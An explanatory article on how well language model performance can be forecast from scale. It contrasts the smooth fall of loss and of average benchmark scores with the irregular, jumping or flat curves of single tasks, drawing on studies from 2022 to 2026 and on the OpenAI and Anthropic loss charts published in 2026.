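# Average benchmark scores and single tasks: what can be predicted as language models scale

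## What is being predicted when a model's performance is forecast?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers can reliably improve such a model by scaling it up, which means giving it more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more text to learn from and hence more computation. Large training runs are expensive, so developers train small models first and use them to try to forecast how a large one will perform. These forecasts are accurate for some quantities but poor for others. As a model grows, its error in predicting text usually falls smoothly, and its average score over many tests tends to rise smoothly. Its score on a single kind of problem can stay flat for a long stretch and then jump, or it can stall or get worse.

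GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI presented in 2020, shows the contrast in three-digit addition. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Over the same range of sizes, GPT-3's error in predicting text fell smoothly. The models were not specially trained to add. The testers put a few solved examples into the input and then posed a new sum, a method called few-shot prompting. No GPT-3 model had between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the score jumped at some point in that gap or rose steadily through it.

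### Compute and loss

The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives 2.3 × 10²² operations for the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 3.1 × 10²³ for the 175-billion-parameter one. By that formula, both figures imply about 300 billion training tokens. The rise from 8% to 80% on addition took a little over thirteen times the compute.

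Loss measures a model's error in predicting text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss on this token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5 and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens of a text it has not seen before, and lower is better. Some authors instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and so carries the same information.

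Loss has recently become relevant to policy as well as engineering. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using it to compare different developers' models and published OpenAI's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded in December with Anthropic's. Loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, when it learns to predict text. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A forecast of loss is therefore only distantly related to most of what people want to know about a model.

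It is, however, a forecast with a simple formula behind it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the basic observation: loss declines predictably with model size, data and compute, following a power law. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, write it for compute as

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

Here C is training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because text is not fully determined by what precedes it. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The rest, λC^(−η), is the reducible loss. The constant λ sets how large it is at a given level of compute, and the exponent η sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

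Suppose, for illustration, that E is 1.7, η is 0.05, and a model has a loss of 2.7, so that the reducible part is 1. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and the loss drops to 2.59. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.49. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so a plot of reducible loss against compute is a straight line with slope −η when both axes are logarithmic.

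The constants are specific to one training recipe. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on more tokens per parameter, η stayed about the same but λ changed, so the line shifted but kept its slope. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted OpenAI's published figures by release date and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Data and methods can change between releases along with compute, so a bend in that plot does not refute a power law for a fixed recipe, but it does show that such a law is of little use for predicting how the next recipe will perform.

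### Scores, chance and averages

An item is a single test question, such as one sum. A task is a set of similar items scored together, such as three-digit addition, and a benchmark is a published test made of one or more tasks. The average score is the mean of the scores on several tasks. Each task has equal weight unless stated otherwise, so a task with a hundred items counts as much as one with ten thousand.

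A score is hard to interpret without its chance level, the score that guessing would get. For three-digit addition, where the model must write out the answer, chance is close to zero. For a multiple-choice test with four options, it is 25%. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by the distance from chance to a perfect score. The correction matters most near the bottom of the scale. On MMLU, a four-option benchmark covering subjects from mathematics to law, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, according to Ganguli and colleagues, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. After correction, 30% becomes about 7% and 60% becomes 47%, which shows that the smaller models were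 close to chance.

### Fitting a curve and extrapolating it

Fitting a curve means choosing its constants so that it passes close to the results of existing models. Extrapolating means using the same curve to estimate a value for a model larger than any of them. Only extrapolation is a forecast, and a curve that fits well can still forecast badly. For example, suppose someone in 2020 had seen GPT-3's addition scores only up to 13 billion parameters, which were all near zero except for a single 8%. They could have drawn a curve close to those points that reached 20% at 175 billion parameters, or one that reached 90%.

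Krajewski and colleagues fitted several formulas to the scores of models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. A flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend at one point, fitted the smaller models more closely than a simple power law did, with a typical deviation of 0.7 percentage points against 1.1. But it predicted the larger models less accurately, with an average error of 2.7% of the true score against 2.0%. The difference is modest, but choosing between these two formulas by their fit would have meant choosing the worse predictor. The extrapolation was also short, since a factor of 6.7 in compute is about half the factor separating the two largest GPT-3 models.

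Studies also report prediction error in two ways. Absolute error is the gap between prediction and result in percentage points, and relative error is that gap divided by the result. If a forecaster predicts 12% and the model scores 10%, the absolute error is 2 points and the relative error is 20%. If the prediction is 92% and the result is 90%, the absolute error is still 2 points, but the relative error is only about 2%. Krajewski and colleagues' power law missed by an average of 1.5 points on both PIQA, a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, and LBPP, a set of programming problems. The relative error was 1.9% on PIQA and 13.4% on LBPP, where scores were far lower.

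Relative errors are also hard to compare between studies that predict different quantities. Gadre and colleagues predict the share of items a model gets wrong, while Krajewski and colleagues predict the share it gets right. If a model is forecast to get 92% of items right and gets 90%, the relative error is about 2%. The same forecast, expressed as the share wrong, is 8% against a result of 10%, a relative error of 20%.

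### Two routes from compute to a score

A forecaster can predict a score directly from compute. Krajewski and colleagues use the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1, after correction for chance, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the score approaches 100%. If α is such that ten times the compute halves the right-hand side, a score of 0.4% rises to about 6%, 25%, 50% and 71% with successive tenfold increases. A smooth formula can therefore produce a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply, so the shape of GPT-3's addition curve does not by itself rule out a forecast.

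The other route is to predict loss from compute with the power law, then predict the score from loss. For the second step, Gadre and colleagues use Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL), where Err is the average error rate over a set of tasks, ε is the level it approaches when loss is very high, and k and γ are fitted constants. This route is attractive because loss keeps improving even where scores stay flat. Wei and colleagues examined six tasks on which small models scored at or near chance, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in those models.

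In a two-step forecast, any error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score, and Krajewski and colleagues attribute their poorer results with this method to that compounding. More fundamentally, *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models with the same loss can score differently on a task. Direct forecasts have a similar problem, since the same paper found that two models trained with equal compute on different data scored differently. Either kind of forecast therefore holds, at best, for models that share a training recipe.

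### The thesis of 2022

Ganguli and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company Anthropic, generalized the contrast between smooth loss and jumping scores, arguing that large models combine predictable general performance with unpredictable specific capabilities. The predictability encourages investment because a developer can calculate what a given improvement in loss will cost. But the developer cannot say beforehand what the finished model will be able to do, including what harm it might do.

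"General performance" here covers two claims of unequal strength. The first is that loss falls predictably with scale, which extensive evidence already supported. The second is that lower loss correlates with better scores on average across many tasks, though Ganguli and colleagues themselves call this correlation loose. They also state that smooth general improvement does not imply smooth improvement on any particular task.

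Ganguli and colleagues compare a model's smooth overall improvement and its abrupt jumps on single tasks to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average of a season because individual values vary more than broad averages do. Any one task is also a tiny part of the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to all possible continuations. As a rough illustration, suppose that one token in a million of the test text is the answer to a sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.2, but the loss over the whole text falls by only about 0.000004, too little to notice on a plot. The overall loss curve can therefore look smooth even when performance on one task jumps. This does not explain why a jump happens at one scale and not another, which Ganguli and colleagues say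 is unclear.

Their examples are also less alike than the thesis suggests. Three-digit addition is a single narrow task, but MMLU, where Gopher's score jumped, is an average over 57 subjects, so averaging did not make that curve smooth. In the remaining example, Google models wrote computer programs, and the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. The score more than doubled, but it rose by only 7 percentage points, which is arguably not abrupt.

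These cases show that some curves bent sharply, but not whether a forecaster could have predicted the bends, because Ganguli and colleagues did not test a forecasting method on any of them. Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues went further. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating the smaller models' performance could not predict it. That counts against extending a flat line of scores, but leaves open whether a forecast made via loss, or from a finer measure of the answers, would do better.

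Later evidence is mixed. Gadre and colleagues predicted one model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within 0.05% in relative terms, but their prediction of its error rate on a single task was off by 26%. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) confirms that performance on some tasks plateaus or worsens with scale, but reports that a learned forecasting method predicted accuracy on 66 single tasks with an average error of only about 2 percentage points.

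## How closely do averages over many tasks follow loss and compute?

The 0.05% figure comes from an experiment in which Gadre and colleagues tested whether training runs that use little compute can forecast the average score of one that uses much more. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Training length ranged from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter gave close to the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Developers often train far beyond that, because a small model trained for longer takes less compute to run than a large one.

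To cover short and long training with one formula, Gadre and colleagues extended the power law for loss:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

M is the number of training tokens per parameter, and a and b are fitted constants. The bracketed expression replaces the constant λ in the simpler law.

Gadre and colleagues predicted a larger model's average error rate in two steps. They first predicted its loss, then converted that loss into an average error rate using the curve Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL), which they had fitted to the small models' measured losses and average error rates. L is always the loss on the same held-out sample of C4, whichever dataset the model was trained on.

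Gadre and colleagues used five models for the loss formula, the largest with 411 million parameters, which took about 100 hours of computing on an A100 data-centre chip. For the error formula they added a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which brought the total to about 1,000 hours. Their main target, a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens, took 17,000 hours.

For RedPajama, the fitted curve relating average error to loss L is Err(L) = 0.857 − 2.21·exp(−0.715L). The loss formula gives a loss of about 2.46 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which corresponds to an average error rate of about 48% on the curve. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the same formulas give a loss of 2.80 and an error rate of 56%. Assuming that the larger model would do no better than the smaller one would therefore give a prediction that is off by about 17% in relative terms, so a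 forecast must be more accurate than that to be useful.

### Averages and single tasks in the same experiment

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average over 17 tasks and the error rates on four single tasks. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and OpenBook QA tests elementary science combined with common knowledge. In LAMBADA the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it must choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. The table gives the relative error of each forecast for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

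| Forecast | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBook QA | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
| HellaSwag | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |

The worst forecast of the average missed by 2.94%, while the median miss on a single task was about 17%. These percentages are relative to the share of items the model actually gets wrong. If a model got 30% of HellaSwag wrong, a miss of 82% would mean a forecast of about 5% or 55%, which is useless for most purposes.

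The 17 tasks include ARC-Easy, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, so the forecast of the average was accurate even though the forecasts for some individual tasks were not. Forecasts that are too high on some tasks and too low on others can offset each other. HellaSwag counts twice in the average, once with solved examples in the input and once without.

### How much of the precision is luck?

A relative error of 0.05% on an error rate of 48% is about 0.02 percentage points, and the tests are too coarse to support that precision. One of the 17 tasks, Novel Concepts, has only 32 questions. Since every task has equal weight, a single different answer on it moves the average by 0.18 percentage points, about eight times the reported prediction error.

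Gadre and colleagues predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.7% and its average error, which they calculated from the predicted loss, to within 0.05%. With their constants, a 0.7% miss in loss shifts the predicted average error by about 1% in relative terms, so the error in the loss forecast and the error in the curve from loss to score must have nearly cancelled.

The errors for the other training sets, 0.14% and 2.94%, and a separate test on longer training give a better idea of what to expect. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, the forecast average was off by 3.6%. This model had 640 tokens per parameter, whereas all but one of the models in the fit had 20. The loss forecast was again accurate to within 0.7%, so most of the error probably came from converting loss to score. A forecast that is off by a few percent is still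 much more accurate than assuming no improvement.

That accuracy depends heavily on one training run. When Gadre and colleagues fitted the error formula without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the miss on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, and on RefinedWeb from 2.94% to 15.79%. On C4 it rose only to 0.42%. The largest model left in the fit had 411 million parameters, and its average error rate was about 63% according to the constants fitted on RedPajama. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's actual error rate was about 48%, so a miss of 10.64%, or 5 points, is a third of the improvement between the two models.

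The error formula has three constants, and five models constrain them only loosely. When the fit included the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the target had about 24 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Leaving that model out raised the ratio to about 280, and the forecast was poor on two of the three training sets. Gadre and colleagues therefore recommend using more compute for the models that forecast scores than for those that forecast loss.

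The same comparison casts doubt on the more successful forecasts of single tasks. Eight of the twelve forecasts improved when the 1.4-billion-parameter model was left out, even though it was the model most like the target. The error on ARC-Easy for models trained on C4 fell from 29% to 1%, and the error on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb fell from 82% to 7%. But the error on OpenBook QA for C4 rose from 17% to 96%. Because the errors changed so much and so erratically, an error of 1% on a single task is weak evidence of the method's quality.

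The formula also becomes doubtful far beyond the tested range. In the RedPajama fit, loss cannot fall below E, which is 1.84. The curve gives an average error rate of 26% at that loss, so the formula implies that no amount of compute would bring the average error any lower. None of the models came near that level, so the experiment doesn't show whether the floor is real or results from fitting a convenient formula to a few points.

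### The choice of tasks

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and, to avoid measuring noise, kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. But this rule also excludes tasks on which scores stay near chance until a model is much larger. MMLU, the benchmark on which Gopher's score jumped, is among the excluded tasks.

They therefore repeated the forecast with other thresholds. The average of all 46 tasks was also predictable, with a relative error below 3% for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. Stricter thresholds kept only tasks on which small models did even better, and the error stayed below 10% until the threshold reached about 35 points. The forecast remained fairly stable with as many as 40 of the 46 tasks removed, but the error rose sharply at thresholds of 40 points and above, where very few tasks were left.

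The result for all 46 tasks shows that the forecast did not work only because the tasks were selected favourably. It is less informative about tasks that improve only at larger scales. A task that stays at chance for every model in the experiment adds the same amount to every average, which makes the average easier to predict. The average would be harder to predict if several such tasks began to improve at once, at a scale the small models never reached. Gadre and colleagues leave harder evaluations such as MMLU, with models good enough to score well on them, to future work.

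The reason the error rose at the strictest thresholds is also unclear, because each increase in the threshold left fewer and easier tasks. The error may have risen because a large miss on one task carries more weight when there are fewer tasks, or because of some peculiarity of the easy tasks that remained. Choosing tasks at random would have separated the two explanations.

A developer choosing between training plans needs to know only which model will do better, and small runs predict this fairly well. Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine models with at least 1.4 billion parameters by predicted and by actual average error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

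### The training data changes the link

Each training set in the experiment needed its own curve from loss to average error. Suppose three models, one from each training set, all have a loss of 2.6 on the C4 sample. According to the fitted constants, the one trained on C4 would get about 56% of items wrong, and the other two about 51%. A model trained on C4 is especially good at predicting C4 text, and this advantage does not carry over fully to the tasks. Comparing models by their loss on one sample of text can therefore rank them wrongly when they were trained on different data.

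Loss was harder to predict on text unlike the training data. C4 contains mainly English prose, and the loss of models trained on C4 was often far from the forecast on program code, but stayed within 7.6% of it on German text. Loss was also harder to predict for models trained on only 5 tokens per parameter, which did not follow the trend of the others.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured progress in training methods by an average score because of the problem with comparing losses. They combined a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better model recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7.

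If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match the average score of a 2019 recipe with about a fortieth of the compute. A curve fitted to average score against compute in 2019 would therefore have badly underestimated the models of 2025, even if average scores rose smoothly with compute in both years. Patel and Han's experiment is small by current standards, and they warn that benchmark scores are noisier than loss, so the exact factors may differ for large models, but there is little doubt that newer recipes need less compute to reach the same average score.

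### Loss over time, 2022 to 2026

Trends over calendar time mix all these changes together. The longest public record of this kind, which Pachocki published in November 2026, gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. A loss of 0.91 means that a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

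Cotra, Denain and Cunningham derived the sevenfold acceleration since early 2026 by fitting this record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left out the most recent point, an unreleased internal model. All three work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and METR puts the acceleration at four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

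Even in the period when loss fell slowly, most of the fall came early, and loss then stayed nearly flat. The average fall of 0.022 a year adds up to about 0.08 over three and a half years, which is about the size of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

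Extending that line from February 2026 would have predicted that loss would fall by less than 0.02 over the next nine months. At the new rate, it fell by about 0.12. A power law in compute would not have predicted this faster fall either if compute had kept growing at its earlier pace, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by a smaller absolute amount than the last.

OpenAI may have changed its pace of scaling, its methods or both. In a LessWrong comment, *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits this account, since GPT-5.5 appears to have about the same loss as the much earlier GPT-4.5. If gw is right, the line is steep partly because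 progress was delayed, and it may not continue at the same slope.

The way loss is measured could also distort the curve. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Loss is an average per token, so a new tokenizer can change it even if the model predicts the text no better. The change could hide or exaggerate progress in 2024, but would not explain a bend in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but acknowledges that OpenAI's held-out sample is small.

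Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December, provides a partial check. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, and only roughly.

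None of this is evidence against Gadre and colleagues' formulas, which don't include dates. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not compute, an omission Raschka regrets, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its models stopped following the power law or moved along it faster. But the bend does rule out using the speed of progress from 2022 to 2025 to forecast 2026.

### When loss and scores part ways

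According to Techkoll, two indices that each combine many benchmark results into one number, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, have so far shown no break at the time when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. A sudden fall in loss might have been expected to produce a sudden rise in such broad measures of ability.

The opposite had happened earlier, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article, gives nearly equal losses for OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.904) and its reasoning model o3 (0.902), but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the three, at 0.876, but scored only 137, so ranking the models by loss would have wrongly put it ahead of o3.

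Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. Progress on the fourth followed a single straight trend. That measure is based on WeirdML, a set of programming problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such restricted conditions. So progress can speed up on one broad measure of ability but not on another, depending on what the tests allow a model to do.

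METR researchers have proposed one explanation for both episodes, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output to work towards an answer. Loss measures only the first ability, while the benchmark indices depend on both. Scores could therefore rise quickly while loss stays flat if models get better at using their output, and loss could fall without a matching jump in scores if that improvement slows. This is still a hypothesis, and it was published in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

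In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models with equal base-model loss. He found that their scores on Epoch's index rose over time 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. On these figures, about half of the recent improvement would have occurred with no change in loss. The estimate hardly changed when he measured loss on code, web text or other training data.

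Gadre and colleagues' models had no such training after pretraining, so their link between loss and average error could stay the same while the scores of finished products stopped following it. For finished models, a curve from loss to average score needs refitting whenever the later stages of training change, or it will tend to underestimate the next generation's scores. Ivanov is unsure whether his 52% applies to the leading companies' closed models, where later training may have contributed more or less.

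## How do single tasks behave as models grow?

The smooth averages in Gadre and colleagues' experiment combine results from 46 tasks, most of which have irregular curves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted the published scores on each task against loss and sorted the tasks by the shape of the plot. On 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, the score improved steadily as loss fell. On the other 28, the score fell, wavered, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

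Their standard for steady improvement is a straight line. Under Gadre and colleagues' formula for the error rate, a model with loss L gets a share (1 − ε) + k·exp(−γL) of the items right. On a plot against loss this is a curve, but on a plot against exp(−γL) it is a straight line with slope k. Lourie and colleagues write the general case as

f(y) = a·g(x) + b

Here x is the loss, y is the score, and a and b are fitted constants. The functions f and g stretch or compress the two axes so that the points fall on a line. If one line fits both small and large models, a forecaster can extend it. But some tasks have a structural break, a point where the relationship between loss and score changes, so a line fitted on one side of the break does not predict scores on the other side.

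### Six shapes of curve

Lourie and colleagues call a task predictable if the score rises with little scatter around the trend. ARC-Easy, the school science test, fits this description, since Gadre and colleagues observe that its error rate follows the exponential curve in their formula. In breakthrough scaling, the score starts flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. Gadre and colleagues saw such a step in CS algorithms, which tests simple computer-science problems and is part of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests.

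A task is trendless if the score stays flat or varies so much that no trend is visible. Scores on MathQA, a multiple-choice test of mathematical word problems, stayed around chance throughout Gadre and colleagues' experiment. A task is nonmonotonic if the score switches between rising and falling, as it did on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

On a noisy task, the score rises overall but with wide scatter. Short tests are prone to this. Novel Concepts has only 32 items, so a single answer moves the score by 3 percentage points. Finally, on a task with inverse scaling, the score gets worse as loss improves. A well-known case from outside the 46 tasks is hindsight neglect, in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking.

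Lourie and colleagues defined these classes informally. They report how closely the formula fits each plot, but they set no cut-off and accept that other researchers might class some tasks differently. The boundary between noisy and trendless is especially subjective, because it depends on how much scatter a reader will accept before deciding there is no trend.

### How much weight the 39% can bear

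"Predictable" here means that a curve fits the results of existing models well. Lourie and colleagues did not hold back the largest models and try to forecast their results, and a good fit does not guarantee an accurate forecast. ARC-Easy's error rate follows the expected curve, yet Gadre and colleagues' forecast of it for their largest C4-trained model was off by 29%. The share of tasks that could have been forecast accurately may therefore be lower than 39%.

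The count of regular tasks might also be higher if it used Krajewski and colleagues' formula as the standard. Lourie and colleagues note that a breakthrough task may follow an S-shaped curve, which is smooth but hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Krajewski and colleagues' formula can produce such a curve, and they found that it describes benchmark scores accurately for models with up to 17 billion parameters when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed.

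The models were also small, and Gadre and colleagues had set aside 29 of the 46 tasks because scores were too close to chance. If every model scores near chance on a task, the plot shows no trend, even if larger models would do better. For instance, the Gopher model that did well on MMLU was about 40 times as large as the largest model here.

However, scores near chance don't explain all the irregularity. CommonsenseQA, one of the 17 remaining tasks, was still nonmonotonic. At most 16 of those 17 tasks can therefore be predictable, so at least two of the 18 predictable tasks must be among the 29 set aside.

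The list of 46 tasks includes HellaSwag, MMLU and a simple arithmetic test twice each, in slightly different forms, and 15 of the tasks have fewer than 300 items. The list also includes SIQA, a test of social reasoning for which the testing software contained wrong answers in at least some runs. Lourie and colleagues say they left SIQA out, but their total is still 46. Removing it would change the share only slightly, to 38% or 40%.

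The small number of tasks is a more serious limitation. The 46 tasks are not a random sample of a larger population, but even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the share that scale reliably would run from about 26% to 54%. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites the result as a low-end figure, with "as little as 39%" of tasks scaling reliably, which is a better reading than treating 39% as a constant. The count does show that irregular curves are common in a standard collection of tests, so a forecaster needs evidence that a particular task is regular before extending its curve.

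### The same task in a different setup

Loss on one sample of text is an unreliable way to compare models trained on different data, because using a different sample can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, first by their loss on C4 text and then by their loss on code in 100 programming languages.

On HellaSwag, the models trained on C4 and those trained on RedPajama followed the same curve of score against loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code, the C4 models looked much better, scoring higher even at a worse loss. On CoQA, which poses a series of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code.

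Only the horizontal axis changed in this comparison; each model's score stayed the same. The reversal probably happens because C4 contains very little code. A C4-trained model has to be stronger in general to reach the same loss on code as a RedPajama model, so it tends to score higher on other tasks. The reversal changes which training data looks better at equal loss, but not which data gives the better score for the same compute. A developer can measure the latter directly.

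*Small-Scale Experiments* points to evidence that when the training data stays the same, loss corresponds to capability even if researchers change the model's size, architecture or tokenizer, though performance on single tasks can still change irregularly as models grow.

A task's class can also change between laboratories. Ten of Gadre and colleagues' tasks also appear in the results of DataDecide, a set of models that Magnusson and colleagues released in 2025. Lourie and colleagues measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The checkpoints covered five model sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five training sets and eight points in training.

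Three of the ten tasks showed different trends in the two setups. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. MMLU improved in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed no apparent trend in DataDecide. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of loss among those models, since a trend was clearer over the wider range in Gadre and colleagues' experiment.

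The change in CommonsenseQA is harder to explain. The two groups used different model architectures, prompts and numbers of solved examples, and Gadre and colleagues' version of the test had fewer answer options. Because all of these differed at once, we cannot tell from this comparison which of them mattered. The claim that "CommonsenseQA scales smoothly" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version of the test and how it was run.

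The same forecasting method can be much more accurate on some tasks than on others. The learned forecaster in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, which predicts the rest of a training run from its first fifth, missed by an average of 0.5 percentage points on HellaSwag and 5.3 on BoolQ. Always guessing BoolQ's average score in the forecaster's training data would have missed by 7.0 points, so the forecaster was only 1.7 points better than that guess.

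### Does fast progress on a task continue?

A forecaster without a full curve might assume that a task on which models have just improved quickly will improve quickly again. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a May 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, tested this assumption. It used scores from the papers on Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, three families of large models. For each task, it compared the improvement from a small model to a medium one with the improvement from the medium model to a large one.

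A task's improvement from one model to the next was almost uncorrelated with its improvement at the following step. For Gopher, progress up to the model with 7 billion parameters did not predict progress from there to 280 billion, on either BIG-bench tasks or the subjects within MMLU. Progress on Gopher did not predict the gain from Gopher to Chinchilla either. For PaLM, the gains between 8 and 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variance in the gains between 62 and 540 billion, a correlation of about 0.2.

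The poster had expected the correlation to be either positive or negative. It should be positive if some tasks are easy and others hard, because fast progress on a task would then continue. If scores are mostly noise, it should be negative, because a lucky result for the medium model would make the first improvement look large and the next one small. The poster thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time.

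Several commenters blamed the data. Many of MMLU's subjects have only about 100 questions, while one has 1,534. One commenter noted that the benchmark's creators advise against drawing conclusions from single subjects. Another objected that 62 tasks scored on the same few models are not 62 independent observations, because any quirk of one model affects all of them. On this view, a better test would use many models spanning several orders of magnitude in scale.

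The poster answered that noise alone could not explain a correlation of zero, and ran a simulation to show it. The reasoning also works on paper. Suppose each measured score contains an independent error with variance σ². The medium model's error raises the first improvement and lowers the second by the same amount, so if the scores differ only by noise, the covariance between the improvements is −σ². Each improvement has variance 2σ², so the correlation is −0.5. Now suppose that each task also has its own rate of improvement, the same in both steps, and that these rates have variance τ² across tasks. The correlation becomes

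(τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

This is zero when τ² equals σ², meaning that the true differences between tasks' rates of improvement are about as large as the apparent differences caused by noise. The poster was therefore right that pure noise would not give zero, but zero does not imply that tasks have no lasting differences. One commenter also argued that there must be just enough signal to offset the noise.

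The cancellation also doesn't have to be exact. With about 60 tasks, a measured correlation between roughly −0.25 and 0.25 is hard to distinguish from zero. By the formula, any τ² between 0.4 and 2 times σ² would produce a correlation in that range, so a series of near-zero results is less surprising than it looks. When the poster repeated the test on the smallest Gopher models, the correlation was negative, as expected when models score near chance and most of the variation is noise.

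Other commenters objected to measuring improvement in percentage points, since a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Suppose four tasks start with scores of about 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, and each increase in scale multiplies the odds of a right answer by nine. The scores rise to about 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% after the first increase, and to about 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% after the second. Although all four tasks follow the same rule without noise, the correlation between the first and second improvements, in percentage points, is only about 0.1.

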